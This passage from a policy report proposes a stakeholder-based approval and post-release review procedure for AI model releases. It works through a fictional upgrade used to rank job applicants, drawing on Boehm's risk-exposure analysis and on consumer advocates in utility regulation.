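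Published weights do, however, protect the option to keep using the model. OpenAI's users lost GPT-4o because the company held the only copies. If future historians want to study the models of the 2020s, or future patients depend on a model that its maker has abandoned, they will be grateful for a copy that no company could delete. So the proxy has to decide which option is more valuable, keeping the model or getting rid of it. For a model that can help make biological weapons, the option to get rid of it is fairly obviously more valuable.

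Social changes are harder to undo than software changes. Suppose hospitals use a model to read X-rays and stop training radiologists. After 20 years they could still turn the model off in an afternoon, but training a radiologist takes a decade or more, and few people would be left to teach. There could be a similar shortage of mathematicians if the young ones who doubt they have a future at universities leave. Nobody can undo AI's discovery of weaknesses in the internet's cryptography either, however carefully the companies guard the details.

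The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. A hospital could avoid part of this problem by keeping some radiologists in practice from the start, though the expense will look wasteful in every year the model works well.

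Refusing a release can also be irreversible. If a model would have helped chemists find a drug in 2028, and a cautious reviewer holds the model back until 2030, the later release cannot help patients who died in between. Those patients were already alive when the reviewer decided, so the non-identity problem gives no reason to doubt that the delay made them worse off.

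## What would a workable approval step look like?

A workable approval step has to take account of people who are absent from the release review and may want opposite things from it, usually without being able to ask them. A patient waiting for a new drug needs the model soon, while a rejected job applicant would be better off if the developer tested it for longer.

The procedure below is this report's own construction. Boehm did not propose it, and no AI developer appears to use it. It keeps his repeated reviews and his test of critical conditions, and adds proxies, fixed limits and a further review after release. The reviewers:

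1. list the affected parties;
2. state each party's win condition, and the evidence that would show whether the model meets it;
3. give each absent party a proxy, or record that it has none;
4. separate the conditions that people may bargain over from the limits that they may not;
5. record every objection and the answer to it;
6. set the conditions on which the developer will withdraw the model;
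7. review the model again after release.

### An upgrade called Heron 4

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model called Heron 3 and wants to replace it with Heron 4. (Both models and all figures about them are fictional.) Heron 4 can translate medical letters into 40 languages that Heron 3 handles badly. Employers already use Heron 3 to rank job applications, and the developer plans to switch them to Heron 4.

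A developer can list the affected parties more easily for an upgrade than for a first release, because it can see what customers do with the current model. The National Research Council's *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007), which set out an early version of Boehm's later model, recommends using results chains to find success-critical stakeholders. A results chain traces how a project's output is supposed to lead to the benefit its backers want. In Heron 4's case, the model ranks the applications, a recruiter uses the ranking to draw up a shortlist, and the employer fills the post. To find third parties as well, the developer has to ask who could lose at each link, such as the applicants who miss the shortlist at the second.

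The finished list might look like this:

| Party | Win condition | Evidence | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | Heron 4 does their current work at least as well | A month with both versions, and questions some weeks later | Randomly chosen subscribers |
| Employers | Better shortlists at the same price | Rankings for vacancies they have already filled | Their own staff |
| Job applicants | No penalty for a gap in their career | Pairs of applications that differ only in the gap | An applicants' advocate |
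| Patients waiting for translations | Accurate letters, soon | Checks by bilingual doctors | A patients' organisation |
| People who start work in the 2040s | Some recruiters can still judge applications without AI | A yearly survey of employers | Nobody |

The developer could fill the last cell by telling an employee to speak for people in the 2040s. Leaving it blank is probably better, because the reviewers can then see that nobody has argued for those people, while a token proxy might reassure the reviewers.

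Most updates don't need all this work. The National Research Council thought the plan for a small, uncontroversial first phase could fit on one page. The plan for an update that only fixes a spelling error could be just as short. Heron 4 needs a longer review because it will change how employers treat people who have no say in the matter.

### Who checks the evidence?

To test the applicants' win condition, the developer writes 10,000 pairs of job applications that are identical except that one in each pair has a year's gap in the applicant's career. The developer has already published a limit that allows Heron 4 to recommend applicants with a gap at most 1 percentage point less often than the others. The difference in the test is 0.6 points, so the model appears to pass.

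In Boehm's later model, independent experts would have to validate that result. The USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering, which Boehm founded, said these experts should check how realistic the assumptions are, how representative the scenarios are, how thorough the analysis is, and whether it covers the main off-nominal conditions.

The applicants' advocate thinks the scenarios are unrepresentative. The developer's imaginary applicants were out of work for a year, but many of the advocate's clients have been out for four or five, often because of illness or children. When the experts repeat the test with real applications that her clients have agreed to share, the difference is 2.4 points. The developer retrains the model, which reduces the difference to 0.8.

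This exchange is useful only if it happens before the decision. The National Research Council wanted experts and stakeholders to receive the evidence before the review meeting, and the developers to hear of any shortfalls in time to prepare a response. Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, by contrast, the outside reviewer reports after the executives have decided.

Who writes the tests also matters. In the successful version of the imagined drone programme in *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model*, the customer and a group of independent experts first work out the scenarios, which include communications failures, disabled aircraft and garbled data as well as missions that go smoothly. The customer then chooses four companies to build prototypes, and the experts judge the results. In the last round of the competition, $25 million of the $225 million budget goes to the experts' evaluations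 and the customer's own preparation. These figures are illustrative too, but they suggest that Boehm and his co-authors expected serious checking to take a noticeable share of the money.

A fixed test can also make a product worse. Boehm and colleagues describe a suite of 3,000 tests for Ada compilers, the programs that turn source code written in the Ada language into something a computer can run. Vendors patched their compilers to pass the suite, and the patched products were often less robust than the earlier trial versions. The experts reviewing Heron 4 should therefore keep some of their test applications secret and replace them for the next model.

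### Limits, bargains and objections

The National Research Council advised stakeholders to talk about "goals" or "value propositions" rather than "requirements". It pointed out that the dictionary defines a requirement as something "claimed or asked for by right and authority", and that people who make such claims are hard to bargain with. It made an exception where vagueness would be dangerous, as with the controls of a safety-critical system.

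This is good advice for people who take part in the negotiation and can protect their own interests. An absent party needs some claims of right, because the negotiators have little reason to protect its goals. The review of Heron 4 should therefore include both goals and requirements. The price, the release date and the number of languages are goals that the parties can trade against one another. The 1-point limit is a requirement, so the employers cannot loosen it by offering to pay more. Gotterbarn wanted Boehm's negotiations to have limits of this kind.

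The limits should come from the law where it sets them. Where it doesn't, the developer should publish its own limits before testing starts, so that it cannot choose ones the model has already met.

The advocate can block the release only by showing that the model breaches a limit, and the independent experts decide whether she has shown it. This power is much narrower than a general veto, and she cannot sell it or use it to settle a score. But unless a law backs her veto, it lasts only as long as the developer keeps its promise to respect it.

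Each of the other objections goes into a public record with the developer's answer, the name of the person who has to act on it, and a date. Boehm's list of "hazardous spiral look-alikes" included "impeccable spiral plans with no commitment to managing the risks identified", and a long list of objections that nobody has to act on would be an example.

The reviewers then choose among four outcomes, which the National Research Council set out for every commitment point. If the risks are negligible, the project can skip the next round of analysis. If the risks are acceptable, the project proceeds as planned. If they are serious but the developer can address them, the project goes back a step, as it did when the advocate's test produced a difference of 2.4 points. If they are too great, the developer changes the project's scope or stops the project.

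### Boehm's sums for a release date

The retrained Heron 4 meets its limits, but it may have faults that nobody has found. The developer could release it now or test it for another four or eight weeks. Boehm discussed this kind of choice using a quantity he called *risk exposure*:

risk exposure = probability of a loss × size of the loss

If a release has a 20 percent chance of a fault that would cost the developer $50 million, the developer's risk exposure is $10 million. Over many such releases, the developer would lose about that much per release on average.

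In his example of testing a product before shipping it, Boehm added up two risk exposures. The exposure from defects falls as testing continues, because the team finds faults and those that remain tend to be less costly. The exposure from delay rises, because competitors become more likely to enter the market and the seller earns less from the remaining market. The best time to ship is when the sum is lowest, and that point comes much sooner for an internet start-up than for the makers of a nuclear power plant.

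Both losses are the seller's own lost profit, so the rejected applicants barely affect the total, because they can do little to harm the seller.

Suppose that four more weeks of testing Heron 4 would halve the chance of a serious fault to 10 percent, and eight weeks would halve it again to 5 percent. A fault would cost the developer $50 million and 20,000 applicants $10,000 each, which is $200 million for the applicants as a group. Patients lose more with each successive week of delay, because more of them would have started using the model's translations by then.

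| Expected losses, in $ million | Release now | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, from defects | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Developer, from delay | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Total for the developer | 10 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Applicants, from defects | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Total including applicants | 50 | 28 | 20.5 |
| Waiting patients, from delay | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Total including waiting patients | 50 | 38 | 45.5 |

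A developer that counts only its own losses should release after four weeks. Adding the applicants' losses moves the best release time to eight weeks, and then adding the waiting patients' losses moves it back to four. So counting absent parties can favour either delay or speed, and a reviewer who includes only the victims of defects will tend to wait too long.

The final answer matches the developer's own only by coincidence. If a fault cost applicants twice as much, the last row would be 90, 58 and 55.5, and eight weeks would be best. Boehm warned that organisations need a fair amount of calibrated experience to estimate these probabilities and losses. A developer may have that experience with its own lost sales, but hardly anyone has it with applicants' lost wages, which are the largest losses in the table. The developer should therefore publish a range for each figure and let the proxies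 challenge it.

### After the release

Suppose the developer tests Heron 4 for four more weeks and then releases it. Before the release, the developer agrees to conditions for withdrawing the model from hiring. Each month an outside auditor runs 1,000 new pairs of applications through Heron 4. If applicants with a career gap do worse by more than 3 percentage points, the developer must return employers to Heron 3 within two days. The 3-point limit is looser than the 1-point limit for release because results from a smaller sample vary more by chance.

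The developer should set the threshold before Heron 4 starts earning money, because after that somebody at the company will be able to find a reason to discount a bad month.

Withdrawal also requires a fallback. In another example from Boehm and colleagues, a phone company wants to add a retina scanner to its next model. The scanner might be unsafe or hard to fit in, but going ahead is reasonable because the company can still postpone the scanner to the following model. Heron 4 has a comparable fallback only while the developer keeps Heron 3 running, so the agreement should specify how long that will be.

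The reviewers meet again three months after release. By then some landlords have started using Heron 4 to choose tenants, which nobody expected. Rejected tenants now get their own row and, if possible, a proxy. The advocate interviews 100 recently rejected applicants, and the reviewers check the developer's estimate of a 10 percent chance against the faults people have found. One release isn't enough to tell whether that estimate was right, but after 20 or 30, developers would start to have the calibrated experience that Boehm said they needed.

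### Would developers choose friendly proxies?

A developer that picks the applicants' advocate will be tempted to pick an agreeable one. American electricity regulation has long dealt with this problem by letting someone else choose. Many electricity companies are local monopolies, so a state commission decides what they may charge after hearing from the company and others. A household would save too little from a lower rate to justify hiring a lawyer. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) studies how state legislatures responded in the 1970s and 1980s by creating independent consumer advocates with the resources and authority to intervene.

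These advocates seem to make a difference. According to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016), regulators in states that have them tend to set lower rates for households relative to other customers, and to allow the companies a lower return on their shareholders' money. In Ontario, which had no such advocate, large industrial and commercial organisations dominated consumer representation. Employers would probably dominate a release review too if the developer simply invited "customers".

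Some of the difference may arise because the states that created advocates were already more willing to side with households. Holburn and Bergh estimated that political conditions affected a state's decision to create an advocate more than rising fuel costs did. But even after adjustment for other differences between states, allowed returns from 1980 to 2007 were about 0.45 percentage points lower in states with advocates. This is better evidence than exists for most kinds of proxy, because it measures regulators' decisions rather than participants' satisfaction.

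In the same records, electricity companies went through fewer rate reviews in states with advocates, perhaps because they put off asking for increases. An AI developer facing a tough advocate could similarly avoid a full review by releasing Heron 4 as a dozen small updates to Heron 3. When to hold a review should therefore depend on the total change since the last one.

An AI advocate would also have a harder job than an electricity advocate. Households nearly all want lower bills, but applicants and waiting patients disagree about the release date, so a single advocate for "the public" would have to choose between them. It would be better for a public body to appoint several advocates and fund their salaries through a levy on developers. A legislature could still abolish them if they became a nuisance, as the Knesset did with its commission for future generations.

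### Can a proxy judge technical evidence?

Few advocates for job applicants will know how to train a neural network, but they may not need to. The advocate in the Heron review found the flaw in the developer's test because the imaginary applicants did not resemble her clients, and independent experts did the statistics. The experts alone might have missed the flaw, since testing a one-year gap seems sensible if you have never met the people concerned.

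Proxies can also learn technical material. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how American AIDS activists in the 1980s taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with the scientists who designed drug trials. They complained, among other things, that trials excluded people taking other medicines, although many of the patients who would eventually use the drugs took other medicines too. Researchers came to accept some of their arguments, and activists gained seats on the committees that planned government-funded trials.

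Even so, the activists disagreed about how much uncertainty a dying patient should accept. They had first campaigned for faster access to drugs, but in 1994 one organisation, the Treatment Action Group, asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before approving it. Other activists were furious. Both sides spoke for people with AIDS and understood the evidence, so more technical training would not have settled the disagreement.

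A lay proxy adds much less for some risks. Knowing the people who would suffer does little to help her judge whether a model can help someone break a cipher. She has to depend on experts for that, and the most useful thing she can do is make sure the developer didn't choose those experts.

### What if a rival doesn't wait?

Suppose a competitor is about to launch a similar model, so that waiting four weeks would cost Heron's developer $10 million instead of $3 million, and waiting eight weeks would cost $25 million instead of $8 million. The developer's own total losses would then be $10 million if it released now, $15 million if it waited four weeks and $27.5 million if it waited eight, so it would rather release now. With everyone's losses included, the totals are $50 million, $45 million and $62.5 million, so waiting four weeks is still best overall. To wait that long, the developer would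 have to give up $5 million for other people's benefit.

These totals probably overstate the cost of waiting, because some of the profit the developer loses goes to its competitor and isn't lost to society as a whole.

The more serious problem is that waiting protects applicants only if employers wait too. If they switch to a competitor's model with the same fault, the delay costs the developer sales and helps no applicant. Boehm thought in 2000 that sellers and users of commercial software were becoming more aware of the market risks of buggy products, which would give a careful seller some advantage. That advantage depends on customers noticing the faults, and an employer may never find out that the model ranked its best applicant 40th.

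A law requiring every developer to hold the same review would work best, because antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree on one themselves. Until such a law exists, a developer can limit its losses by delaying only the uses that need more testing.

### Who loses under the best total?

In the Heron table, releasing after four weeks has the lowest total cost, $7.5 million less than waiting eight weeks. It saves the patients $15 million and the developer $2.5 million, but costs the applicants $10 million more. Someone who saw only the totals in the bottom row would not know that the applicants were worse off.

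Counting losses in money also makes poorer people's losses look smaller. If a rejection costs an applicant in London $10,000 in wages and an applicant in Lagos $1,000, ten rejections in Lagos count the same as one in London. A developer that strictly followed this measure would test its riskiest features where people are poorest.

The reviewers can partly correct for this by showing the number of people harmed next to the dollar amounts, with a separate row for each group. The fixed limits also help, because the developer has to meet them before anyone adds up the totals. For example, if a 2.4-point penalty for a career gap is over the limit, the patients' gains cannot offset it.

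Separate rows also make it easier to spot a better plan. The applicants' losses all come from hiring and the patients' from waiting for translations, so the developer doesn't need one release date for both. Suppose it releases the translations now, if the bilingual doctors are satisfied, and keeps employers on Heron 3 for eight weeks. The patients lose nothing, and the applicants' expected loss is $10 million. Even if the developer bears the full $10 million defect loss of an immediate release and the full $8 million delay loss of a late one, the total is $28 million, compared with $38 million for releasing everything after four weeks.

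The developer might not like this plan, because its losses could rise from $8 million to as much as $18 million. It would also have to stop employers from using the translation version to rank applicants. It could forbid this in its terms and watch for obvious cases, but a recruiter who pastes in a few applications at a time would be hard to catch.
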